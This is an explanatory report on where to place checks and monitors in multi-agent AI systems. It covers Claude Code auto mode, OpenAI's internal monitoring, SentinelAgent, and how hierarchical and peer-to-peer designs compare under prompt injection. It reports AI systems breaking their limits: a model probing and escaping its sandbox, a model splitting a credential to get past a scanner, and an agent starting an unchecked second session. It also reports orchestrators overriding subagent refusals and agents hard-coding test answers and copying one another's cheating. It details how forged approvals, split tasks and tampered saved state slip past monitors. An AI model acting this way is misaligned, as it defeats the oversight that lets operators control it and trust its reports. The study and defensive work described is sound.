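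An auditor would have a harder job than the agent, which was given the correct result and the fact that each run had failed. Without the correct result, the agent found the right step in only 26 percent of cases, even with the full record. But the experts didn't always agree on the step, so no method could be expected to match their labels perfectly.

Chen and colleagues did not test the orchestrator's record by itself. That record would include what the orchestrator had read but not the subagents' tool calls, where many of the faults probably were. Components that handled websites, files or code caused around half of the failures. Orchestrators and planners caused 18 to 29 percent, well below the share that Zhu and colleagues attributed to orchestrators. Such figures depend a lot on the system and on the rule for assigning blame.

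In Magentic-One, Microsoft's system with an orchestrator and a task ledger, the agent found 52 percent of the decisive errors that occurred in the last third of a run, but only 8 percent of those in the first third. Yet most of Magentic-One's failures began early, with planning and the choice of subagents. A bad assignment can look reasonable until the work that depends on it fails.

### Ten reports instead of 500 actions

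Reading only the reports saves a lot of effort. Suppose ten subagents take 50 actions each, so that an auditor at the orchestrator reads ten reports instead of 500 actions. If half of all faults appear in the reports, and the auditor spots 90 percent of those, it catches

0.5 × 0.9 = 45 percent

of all faults. No auditor who reads only the reports can exceed 50 percent, however capable it is. Replacing this auditor with a perfect one would gain 5 percentage points. Getting 60 percent of faults into the reports, with the same auditor, would gain 9.

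The 45 percent can serve as the detection rate *d* in the earlier model of a central check. In the example with five subtasks and a 10 percent error rate, a check with this detection rate lowers the chance of failure from 41 to 25 percent. This assumes that someone fixes every fault the auditor catches and that the check adds no errors.

The auditor could also read the reports and then open the full logs of a few subagents chosen at random:

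| What the auditor reads | Reports and actions to read | Faults it could see | Faults it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reports | 10 | 50% | 45% |
| Reports and one full log | 60 | 55% | 49.5% |
| Reports and five full logs | 260 | 75% | 67.5% |
| Reports and all ten logs | 510 | 100% | 90% |

These figures hold if a full log shows every fault and the auditor still spots 90 percent of the faults it can see. An auditor reading 500 actions may well be less careful, but it would match the auditor who reads reports even if it spotted only 45 percent of the faults in the full logs.

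An auditor that reads reports raises fewer false alarms than one that reads actions. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of the items it reads, a task with ten reports and 500 actions would produce one false alarm every ten tasks from the reports, but five per task from the actions. Employees who receive five false alarms per task will probably start to ignore all alarms.

The assumption that half the faults are visible is also an average over different kinds of fault. A subagent that adds up a column wrongly will usually report the wrong total, which another figure may contradict. A subagent following an attacker's instructions may leave them out of its report. If only a tenth of such faults appear in the reports, the same auditor catches 9 percent of them. So a company can't measure visibility on accidental errors and assume the result holds for attacks. Random checks of full logs are more robust,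 because a subagent can't predict whether anyone will open its log.

### InconLens: debugging from the orchestrator's messages

*InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a debugging tool that compares several runs of one task to find out why some go wrong. The tool first sets aside the subagents' logs, because the orchestrator's messages show the task's progress more clearly. It converts each orchestrator message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and marks a boundary where two neighbouring messages differ by more than a set amount. A language model then describes each stretch between boundaries as a milestone, such as having found a share price. A developer can merge, split or correct the milestones before the tool uses them to compare runs.

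In the main test, a developer who had taken part in the design study examined five attempts by Magentic-One to rebalance an investment portfolio, none of which had finished the task. She could see from the milestones that the runs had failed at different stages. From the agents' actions, she found that the web agent had kept repeating the same searches in the failed runs, while the orchestrator in more successful ones had switched to having a script fetch the data. She found the reason only in the raw logs, where she could see that websites had blocked the web agent with a test designed to keep out bots.

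This supports a limited version of the second premise. The orchestrator's messages helped the developer find the right part of a long record, but she needed the subagent's log to explain the failure. An auditor with only the messages might have seen that the search had stalled but misidentified the cause.

Five other specialists tried the tool on the same task in sessions of about 70 minutes. They said it would save them time, and they rated the effort and frustration as low. Yan and colleagues did not measure how many faults people find using the tool, or compare it with reading ordinary logs. They warn that the language model may misjudge whether a run has reached a milestone, and that runs of an open-ended task may share few milestones. A company also usually runs a task only once, so an auditor would have nothing to compare the run with.

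### Checkers that read hostile text

A separate auditor can do less damage than an orchestrator if it is corrupted. It needs no tools, so the worst it can do directly is give a wrong verdict. If the only possible verdicts are "allowed" and "denied", it can't pass hostile text back to the agents. An auditor that reads condensed reports also sees less material from untrusted sources than the subagents do.

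But condensing can hide the signs of a forgery, as with the fake recall notice. To judge the notice, the auditor needs to see the original, which is where an attacker would put instructions. If the orchestrator does the auditing, it also lacks a fresh context, because anything that has corrupted its plan is already in its context when it judges the results.

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a separate monitor that collects events from the whole system instead of relying on the orchestrator's record. The monitor draws a graph whose nodes are agents and tools and whose arrows are messages and tool calls. Language models and fixed rules check the nodes and arrows for signs of misuse. The monitor also compares the route that work takes through the graph with a library of suspicious routes, which security experts review. If a route matches, the monitor repeats the other checks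 with a stricter threshold, and if they still find nothing, a person decides.

One of the two case studies used an email assistant built from three agents. Some low-priority emails normally go from a classifier to a responder, which sends a reply. In one attack, an email got the responder to forward a message with a malicious link to a third person. As He and colleagues acknowledge, the attack followed the same route as legitimate work. The monitor therefore couldn't distinguish the two by the shape of the graph, and had to recognise the instructions in the email or the unexpected recipient. Hostile text can influence those judgements about content.

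The other case study used Magentic-One and a file with a false permission error, much like the files Triedman and colleagues used. The file also contained a forged conversation in which the code-running agent raised a security concern, the orchestrator asked the user to confirm, and the user said yes. The real orchestrator then had the attacker's script executed, which uploaded a configuration file to an outside server.

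An auditor who read this record as plain text could easily conclude that the user had approved the upload. The auditor would need each message's author recorded in a separate field to see that the approval came from a file. The same fix worked against forged labels in Dabirsiaghi's tests.

He and colleagues report that SentinelAgent detected the attacks in both case studies, but give no detection rate or false alarm rate. They also assume that attackers never compromise SentinelAgent itself, though they acknowledge that its language models may be vulnerable to hostile text. The tests therefore give little evidence for the third premise.

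More testing would help, but a lack of successful attacks would not prove much. As Anderson pointed out, when a team hired to break into a computer fails, the security of the system is still unknown.

A gate with fixed rules can offer a stronger guarantee. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that the actions its monitor lets through satisfy the written rules, whatever the language model proposes. The proof depends on the monitor intercepting every relevant action and correctly identifying what each one does. Such a gate could enforce a ban on sending customer data to outside addresses, but it couldn't determine whether the user would have wanted a particular email. *Kairos* explains that authorisation often depends on intent that nobody can specify in advance, so a gate that can only allow or block actions will refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

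### Verdicts that come too late

For some tasks, checking the subagents' reports is early enough to prevent harm. If subagents are only gathering material for an answer, the orchestrator can discard a bad report and ask another subagent. In the company assistant, the email agent sends nothing until the orchestrator tells it to, so a check before that instruction could stop a leak even after the database agent had been corrupted.

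Once subagents can change things themselves, a report may describe damage that has already happened. If a subagent takes 50 actions before it reports and is equally likely to do something harmful at any of them, it will take about 25 more actions, on average, between the harmful one and the report. Other subagents may have used its work in the meantime. The auditor in the earlier example detects 45 percent of all faults. If its verdict comes in time for 60 percent of those, it prevents the harm from only 27 percent of all faults.

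A late verdict can still be useful. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss systems that reliably record a breach instead of preventing it. For instance, a military planner who knows that a tactical plan has leaked may be able to draw up a new one. Similarly, a company could cancel a password that an agent had exposed. But computer systems rarely relied on this approach, because a clever attacker could also undo the record of the break-in. A company has the same problem if its only record of a subagent's work is the subagent's own report. A log is more reliable if ordinary software writes it and the agents can't change it.

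Faster monitoring shortens the delay without removing it. SentinelAgent collects events through queues that don't make the other agents wait, so an action may finish before the analysis does. A gate that blocks each action until someone has checked it solves this, but it also slows all the legitimate work.

*Kairos* proposes a compromise in which the agent keeps working while the system holds back the effects of its actions and checks them before release. This adds less overhead than stopping at every proposal if violations are rare. But the agent may go on planning as if a blocked email had been sent. The monitor can't rewind the agent without access to its context, so it has to tell the agent that the email was blocked.

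## Checks that deployed systems place where agents hand over work

Claude Code users can choose an auto mode in which a second model approves or blocks the agent's commands in their place. This model also checks the assignments that an orchestrator gives to subagents and the work they return. Anthropic has published some error rates for auto mode, which provide limited evidence of how well such checks perform.

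Anthropic built Claude Code's auto mode because people had largely stopped reading permission prompts. Users accepted 93 percent of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure had reached 97 percent and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger. Still, they seem to look harder at one decision about a whole task than at a long series of small commands, which is a reason to check near the orchestrator.

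### A subagent's path through auto mode

Many actions skip the second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so these actions run freely. Edits inside the project folder, which a programmer can review afterwards, also run freely. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands, web requests and subagent launches. It uses more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as sending internal data outside or switching off logs.

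Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of the code. The orchestrator decides that a subagent should delete a dozen branches from the shared server. The handoff then goes through these checks:

| When | What the software checks | What happens if it finds a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before the subagent starts | The assignment, against the programmer's own request | The subagent does not start |
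| Before each risky action | The action, against the assignment | The action does not run |
| After each tool returns something | The returned text, for planted instructions | The subagent gets the text with a warning |
| When the subagent finishes | Everything the subagent did | The orchestrator gets the report with a warning |

The first check should stop this deletion, because the request was vague and the programmer may have meant only the branches on their own computer. A later check would probably allow it. Inside the subagent, the orchestrator's assignment takes the place of the user's message, so it would look to the classifier like an explicit order from the user to delete those twelve branches. Peters-Gill and colleagues' attack on an office assistant relied on the same substitution.

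The first two checks therefore back each other up less than they appear to in the table. The second check treats the assignment as authorised, so it may miss most of the dangerous assignments that the first one missed. If each check missed a fifth of dangerous assignments, more could get past both than the 4 percent expected if their misses were independent. The second check is more useful against a subagent that goes beyond a reasonable assignment.

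The check on return is meant to catch a subagent that started with a harmless task and then read something that took it over. In the terms used earlier, it is a monitor, whereas the checks on delegation and on each action are gates. It warns the orchestrator, which decides what to do, but it can't undo anything the subagent did. Triedman and colleagues, and Wang and Mannby, both found that orchestrators sometimes carry on despite a subagent's warning. Orchestrators might be more likely to act on a warning from the software than on one in a subagent's report, but Anthropic gives no figures on this.

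When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without getting around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software pauses for the user's input, or ends the run if no user is present. This limit keeps an orchestrator from responding to every block by trying another agent.

The guide *Claude Code Auto Mode* points out that auto mode ignores any permission settings developers give a subagent. If auto mode followed these settings, a subagent with looser ones would be an easy way around the checks.

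### What the classifier does not read

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's other text and everything the tools returned.

Anthropic removes the agent's words from the classifier's input so that they can't sway its decision. An agent may justify deleting a file by reasoning that the user implicitly agreed, and that reasoning could lead the classifier to approve the deletion. Removing the tool results keeps out most text written by strangers. It would keep out the forged user approval in He and colleagues' case study, so the classifier would judge the upload against the user's real request.

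This works because many dangerous actions look wrong whatever led to them. Sending passwords to an unknown address conflicts with almost any request, so the classifier can flag it even if its input doesn't show that a web page prompted it.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding the agent's words and the tool results made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

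The drawback is that the classifier can't always determine where an agent got its information. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for better protection against planted instructions.

Handoffs make this loss more serious because much of what an orchestrator passes on comes from other agents' reports. In the company assistant, the classifier could flag it if the orchestrator told the email agent to send the customer list to a stranger. But if a forged recall notice had named the wrong part, the tool calls would look normal.

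The check on return has the same limitation, because it reviews the subagent's actions but not whether its report is true. If a subagent only opens files and then passes on a forgery, the classifier has no action to flag. Auto mode therefore offers little protection against the failures that Wang and Mannby found in Claude Code.

### Anthropic's error rates

The guide *Claude Code Auto Mode* (not the work of the same name cited above) dates the launch of auto mode to March 24, 2026. Anthropic first offered it as a research preview on the Team plan, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On August 7, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. Enterprise customers still had to turn it on. In an October 22 update, Anthropic said the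 default would extend to most of its Claude apps on the same three plans the following week.

Anthropic's first error rates are for the mode when it was new and the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier has two stages. The first quickly decides whether to block an action, and leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, the second stage reasons through the same material and can allow the action.

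| | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 from real use | Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 from real use | Data thefts missed, out of 1,000 synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage released about 95 percent of the harmless actions that the first had flagged, but also about 11 percent of the dangerous ones from real use. To see why Anthropic accepted this, suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 actions, the first stage alone would correctly block 93 and wrongly block about 8,500, so roughly one block in 90 would be right. Both stages together would correctly block 83 and wrongly block about 400, so about one block in six would be right. At this lower rate of false alarms, ten subagents taking 50 actions each would run into about two wrongful blocks per task, and a subagent usually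 only has to make a second attempt after each one.

The 17 percent rests on 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing from the sample.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history. An orchestrator's assignment is usually more explicit than a user's request, so apparent consent is even easier to find inside a subagent.

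The August announcement compares the classifier with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

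The gap is too large to be chance, but the testers were working in a test environment, and programmers might be more careful with their own servers. The decline over a session is more worrying because auto mode hands control back to the user after repeated blocks. If that happens late in a long session, the user may be a weaker check than the classifier. But someone who has seen no prompts for hours may read the first one carefully.

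Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have done so according to the task. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more trivial incidents in auto mode, the rate there would look lower even if the mode were no safer.

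Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting invented attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. The improvement also held for attacks that Apollo had kept secret, so Anthropic had not simply tuned the classifier to the examples it knew.

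All these figures describe either checks on actions or the mode as a whole. Neither of Anthropic's accounts gives a separate error rate for the check on delegation or the check on return. Testing those two checks would mean planting bad assignments and compromised subagents and counting how many were flagged.

### Codex and the frameworks for building agents

OpenAI's Codex has a comparable mode called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, compared the two products in July 2026 by running 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review mode carried out 5.83 percent of the attacks.

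The perfect score is weak evidence that auto mode works, because Anthropic's latest models carried out an average of only 0.09 percent of the attacks even without safeguards. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 19.03 percent of the attacks without Codex's Auto-review, which prevented about two thirds of those.

The comparison between the companies also needs some caution. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the test. It also used its own connection to the web browser instead of the companies' products, which have built-in safeguards. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

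Developers who build an orchestrator with a general framework have to decide where to put the checks. OpenAI's Agents SDK records model calls, tool calls and handoffs by default, and developers can add guardrails, which are checks that can halt a run. According to OpenAI's 2025 documentation, when control passes along a chain of agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the last, so neither kind checks a handoff in the middle. Developers can cover part of that gap by putting checks on individual tools.

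LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, treats a system as a graph of steps. It can save the system's state after each step, and a developer can make it pause at a chosen point until a person approves or changes what comes next. Microsoft's Agent Framework, the successor to AutoGen, can export its records in a standard format that other monitoring software can read. In its version of the Magentic design, a person can review the orchestrator's plan before the subagents start.

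These features let an operator see and stop much of what agents do, but a single error rate for a framework would mean little because the rate would depend heavily on where each developer puts the pauses.

A record kept by the framework also covers only the agents that the framework knows about. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case in which one of OpenAI's models needed a command-line tool and started a second Codex session from inside its own, with the second session's permission checks switched off. The second session was effectively a subagent, but the first had started it with an ordinary command. Software that looks for handoffs only in an orchestrator's calls to its official delegation tool would have no record of one. Auto mode's classifier checks shell commands and can refuse such a command, but once the new session is running, its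 actions may not appear in the first session's record.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI learned of that session while testing new safeguards for a model that can work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI had paused internal use of the model after several incidents. In one, the model was supposed to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for publishing them on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it), found one, and published the results.

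In another case, a scanner detected a login credential in what the model was sending and blocked the model. The model then split the credential into pieces to avoid detection, and openly described this as a way around the scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time was not enough, because each step can look acceptable even when the steps together lead to a result nobody would approve.

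An orchestrator could, by accident or design, split a forbidden job between two subagents, and a check on either assignment alone might find nothing wrong. The two assignments appear together only in the orchestrator's record or in a record of the whole system. A check at the handoff would therefore need to cover earlier assignments as well as the current one.

OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the model's whole run. If the model seems to be getting around a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. To test it, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and that it judged all the misses to be low severity, including the unnecessary second Codex session. OpenAI gives no detection rate. Because the situations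 came from known incidents, the test can't show how well the monitor would handle a new kind of misbehaviour.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), from October, describes the company's wider internal system. It has four layers:

- activation probes, which look for warning signs in the numbers inside a model as it runs;
- a model that reviews the agents' work;
- an agent that investigates;
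- a further automated investigation.

People then respond to what the layers find. The stated aim is to let them step in before an incident gets worse, so the system is mainly a monitor. Unlike the other layers, the first doesn't depend on what an agent writes or does. None of the checks Anthropic describes for auto mode is equivalent to it.

OpenAI tests its agent monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the monitors. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testing found gaps in the system as it stood in July 2026.

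### Why saved state needs protection

An orchestrator that runs for hours may crash, or may have to wait overnight for someone to approve a step. Frameworks therefore save its state to a file or database and load it later. This state can include the user's request, the plan, the subagents' reports and a record of what a person has approved.

Anyone who can change the saved state can falsify the orchestrator's record of what has happened. They could add an approval or change the address a report should go to, and the orchestrator would continue from there, even if it had never read a hostile web page. Checks at the handoff might not help. A classifier like the one in auto mode compares actions with the user's messages, and if it took those messages from the altered state, the attacker could have forged a request that matches the action.

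LangGraph had a more direct problem in 2026. When it loaded saved state, it could rebuild program objects as well as plain text and numbers. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026), a security notice from March, warns that an attacker could exploit this by altering the saved state. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026), a notice from June, describes a flaw of the same kind that could let an attacker's code run as the state loads. That code would have the application's permissions, so the attacker wouldn't have to persuade a model or get past any check on tool calls.

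In both cases the attacker first needs write access to the stored state, which usually means they have already broken into something important. GitLab therefore treats the flaws as weaknesses in a second line of defence. Checkmarx's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data* describes a related flaw in LangGraph's cache, which stores earlier results. This flaw affects only applications whose developers have switched the cache on.

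A fix for the June flaw is available, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-48775* advises anyone who hasn't installed it to block unauthorised changes to the stored state. That advice is still sound after the update, which should stop the software from running code hidden in the state but doesn't enable it to detect a false plan or approval written in ordinary text. A company can guard against such false entries by giving agents no direct write access to the store and having separate software sign each saved state with a key that the agents can't read. When loading a state, the orchestrator's software would then reject any whose signature didn't match.

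## Hierarchical and peer-to-peer designs compared

A company worried about relying on one orchestrator could instead let its agents work as equals. That would change how far a fault can spread, which agents can recognise a harmful task, and how hard the system is to monitor. A design can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### How far a fault can travel

In a hierarchy, ten agents need nine two-way links, one between the orchestrator and each of nine subagents. If every agent can message every other, they need 10 × 9 / 2 = 45. A false claim or a planted instruction therefore has fewer routes to spread in a hierarchy, but every route runs through the orchestrator.

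Suppose an agent adopts a fault with probability *q* when it reads a message containing it, and the fault starts in one subagent. The orchestrator adopts it with probability *q*. If it does, it writes to the other eight subagents, and each of them adopts the fault with probability *q*. On average, the fault reaches

*q* + 8*q*²

other agents. Among ten fully connected peers, it reaches 9*q* after a single round of messages. With *q* at 10 percent, that is 0.18 agents in the hierarchy and 0.9 among the peers. With *q* at 90 percent, it is 7.4 and 8.1. The hierarchy therefore contains a fault well only if the orchestrator usually rejects it, and a fault that starts in the orchestrator reaches 9*q* agents, as it would among peers. The value of *q* may also be higher in a hierarchy, since Wang and Mannby found that models believed a forged report more often when it came from a subagent than from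 a peer.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, measured how much damage one faulty agent does. They ran six existing systems on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and made one agent in each introduce subtle mistakes. The tasks were programming, arithmetic, translation and judging texts. Performance fell by 5.5 percent in the hierarchical systems, 10.5 percent in the flat ones, where agents talk back and forth, and 23.7 percent in the linear ones, where each agent passes its work to the next. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchies, 12.1 and 9.2 percent depending on how the researchers introduced the mistakes, so the ranking is more reliable than the numbers. The ranking matches the order of Kim and colleagues' error amplification factors.

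However, the hierarchical systems differed from the company assistant. In one of them, two agents debate the same question and a judge picks the answer. If one debater is faulty, the judge can still choose the other's good answer, but an orchestrator that gives each subagent a different part of the task has no second attempt to compare. The debating system's average score also rose because some planted errors were so obvious that the agents rechecked the work and fixed other mistakes too.

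Review can help without a hierarchy. In a linear programming team, a faulty coder lowered the score from 76.2 to 43.3. Adding an agent that checked every message raised it to 74.4, while only telling the existing agents to challenge each other's work raised it to 70.7. Peers can challenge each other as well as subagents can.

Huang and colleagues also tested faults in agents that hand out work. One system scored 25.3 with a faulty task-giver and 29.3 with a faulty assistant, and another scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer. These results fit the idea that an orchestrator is a weak point, but gaps of four or five points on 164 programming problems could be chance, and neither system was one of the hierarchical ones.

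### Faults that copy themselves

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) deliberately spread a fault by planting instructions that told each agent to pass them on to the next. In chains of agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, the attack succeeded about 20 percent less often when agents saw only part of the message history than when they shared all of it. An agent that ignores the instructions stops them from spreading when messages are limited, but later agents can still read them in a shared history, as they could in AutoGen's fixed-order system.

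In a second experiment, agents in simulated towns met in random pairs, and one agent in each town carried the instructions from the start. The instructions reached all ten agents in the smallest town by turn 4.7 and all 50 in the largest by about turn 10.7, so spreading to five times as many agents took a little over twice as long.

The infection's spread also depended on the agents' memory. Each agent recalled the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency, and the planted text manipulated the model that rated importance. Without that manipulation, the infection died out after three turns.

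*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides newer evidence from much larger networks. The agents received programming problems that each included one wrong test, which correct code always failed. Their instructions told them not to tailor code to the tests. An agent could honestly fail the test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the test's expected answer.

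Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents running on GPT-5.6-luna. Each agent saw its six neighbours' code from the previous round. Such a network has 768 links, compared with 255 in a hierarchy of the same size and 32,640 if every agent could message every other. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were honest, and the other 191 were free to choose. The share that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

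Not all of this cheating came from the planted cheater. It had only six neighbours, about 3 percent of the 191, so most of the agents that cheated in that first round can't have copied it. They may have reacted to seeing honest code fail. In a separate test, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty. Cheating reached 34 percent in networks with random links and 26 percent in those where an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other, but the experiment was too small to show that the difference was real.

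In another of Vaid's experiments, rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the shared record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. An orchestrator could do better by also keeping rejected work out of other agents' contexts, though Vaid did not test this or any hierarchical design.

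An orchestrator that accepted a cheat by mistake could lead more agents to cheat. When a team's record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated. A later note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying only from 96 to 68 percent.

Peers can also spread warnings. When the planted honest agents warned their neighbours about the faulty test, 12 percent of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without the warnings. Choosing another model had a larger effect than any of this. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

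### Who notices that a task is harmful

If the user asks for something harmful, safety depends on whether any agent recognises it and whether its refusal stops the work. Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, tested this at Microsoft Research in November 2025. They compared five multi-agent systems with a single agent, all running on GPT-4o, on four benchmarks:

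- RedCode asks agents to run harmful code.
- Agent Security Bench adds malicious instructions to an ordinary request.
- SafeArena sets harmful tasks on copies of real websites.
- AgentHarm asks for harmful uses of tools.

The table shows the share of harmful tasks that each system fully completed. The researchers have no SafeArena result for the OpenAI system.

| System | RedCode | Agent Security Bench | SafeArena | AgentHarm |
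|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 62.5% | 81.5% | 46.0% | 57.3% |
| Magentic-One, hierarchical | 83.7% | 92.5% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| LangGraph, hierarchical | 52.8% | 75.6% | 16.8% | 19.0% |
| OpenAI Agents, hierarchical | 69.8% | 70.7% | – | 20.5% |
| LangGraph, peer-to-peer | 24.5% | 84.0% | 17.6% | 27.6% |
| Swarm, peer-to-peer | 73.0% | 99.0% | 15.9% | 65.9% |

A different system has the lowest rate on each benchmark. Swarm completed the fewest harmful tasks on SafeArena and the most on Agent Security Bench and AgentHarm. (The published outcomes for the OpenAI system on AgentHarm add up to 113 percent, so its rate there may really be lower.)

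On average, the peer-to-peer systems did better than the hierarchical ones by 20 points on RedCode and 8.5 points on SafeArena, while the hierarchical systems did better on the other two benchmarks. But two hierarchical systems, Magentic-One and the hierarchical version of LangGraph, were 31 points apart on RedCode. On SafeArena and Agent Security Bench, too, the range among hierarchical systems was wider than the gap between the two families' averages. Whether a system has an orchestrator is therefore a poor predictor of how often it will carry out a harmful request.

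LangGraph's peer agents completed 24.5 percent of the RedCode tasks, but they refused only 35 percent. They tried and failed at the other 41 percent, where a better model might have succeeded.

The designs differ more clearly in when they refuse. On SafeArena, LangGraph's hierarchical version refused 53.2 percent of the tasks immediately and 4.8 percent after starting work. Its peer-to-peer version refused 3.6 percent immediately and 44.4 percent after starting work. An orchestrator reads the whole request before any agent acts, so it can refuse immediately, while peers may have already changed something before one of them refuses.

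### How narrow instructions hide a task's purpose

Suppose an employee asks the company assistant to find out where a former colleague lives and when she is usually away from home. The orchestrator asks the database agent for an address and the web agent for the timetable of an evening class. Neither request looks alarming by itself. If the agents worked as peers and all read the original request, any of them could notice its purpose.

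Magentic-One carries this further than most systems, because each subagent performs one action and then returns control to the orchestrator. Its web agent might receive only an instruction to open a site or click a button. LangGraph's subagents receive larger subtasks and can take several actions in a row. Arora and colleagues consider Magentic-One's narrow instructions one of the main reasons that it completed more harmful tasks. They had GPT-4.1 read the logs and record which agent, if any, had stopped each SafeArena task:

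| Hierarchical system | Orchestrator stopped it | Subagent stopped it | No agent refused or warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 3.1% | 30.5% | 66.4% |
| LangGraph | 52.4% | 15.6% | 30.4% |

These figures support the explanation less well than they first seem to. Once a task got past the orchestrator, Magentic-One's subagents stopped it in about 31 percent of cases and LangGraph's in about 34 percent. The systems differ much more in how often the orchestrator refused, and the orchestrator receives the whole request in both. Narrow instructions could still matter, since LangGraph's orchestrator had already removed the most obvious cases and left its subagents the harder ones. But the two systems also differ in other ways. Magentic-One writes a complete plan before carrying it out, and the researchers suspect that its orchestrator follows the plan without reconsidering whether the goal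 is harmful. Separating these causes would require changing one at a time in the same system.

The choice of model also affects how often each agent refuses. When Arora and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, the orchestrator in the OpenAI system stopped 5.5 percent of the AgentHarm tasks, down from 87.4 percent. The subagents made up for much of this by stopping 59.1 percent, up from 2.4 percent. On RedCode, the smaller model hardly ever refused in any role.

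### When the orchestrator tries another agent

In one LangGraph run, the orchestrator gave a harmful task to a subagent, which refused. The orchestrator then gave the same task to a second subagent, which carried it out. Arora and colleagues describe such overrides as rare, and they are rare as a share of all runs. On RedCode, Magentic-One ignored a subagent's refusal or warning in 4.7 percent of runs.

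But a system can override a refusal only in runs where a subagent refuses. Magentic-One's subagents stopped another 9.0 percent of the runs, so the system ignored the objection in about a third of the runs in which a subagent objected. LangGraph did so in about 9 percent of such runs.

Systems could also ignore warnings from the orchestrator itself. On Agent Security Bench, the orchestrator in the OpenAI system refused or gave a warning in 58 percent of runs, and the system continued in three quarters of those. Continuing may have been reasonable in some cases, because the benchmark's requests include an ordinary task that an agent could do while ignoring the malicious part. Even so, the system fully completed the attacker's task in 70.7 percent of all runs.

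### What a refusal is worth

Economists studied the same problem in human organisations. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz compare two ways of arranging people who judge projects and sometimes make mistakes. In their hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a lower bureau and then a higher bureau approve it. In what they call a polyarchy, two firms judge independently, so one can still take up a project that the other has rejected.

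If each judge approves a project with probability *p*, the hierarchy approves it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². The polyarchy accepts more of everything, good and bad. The same holds for two agents checking requests. Suppose each lets through 30 percent of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 10 percent of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent:

| | One checker | Both must agree | Either is enough |
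|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that get through | 30% | 9% | 51% |
| Safe requests refused | 10% | 19% | 1% |
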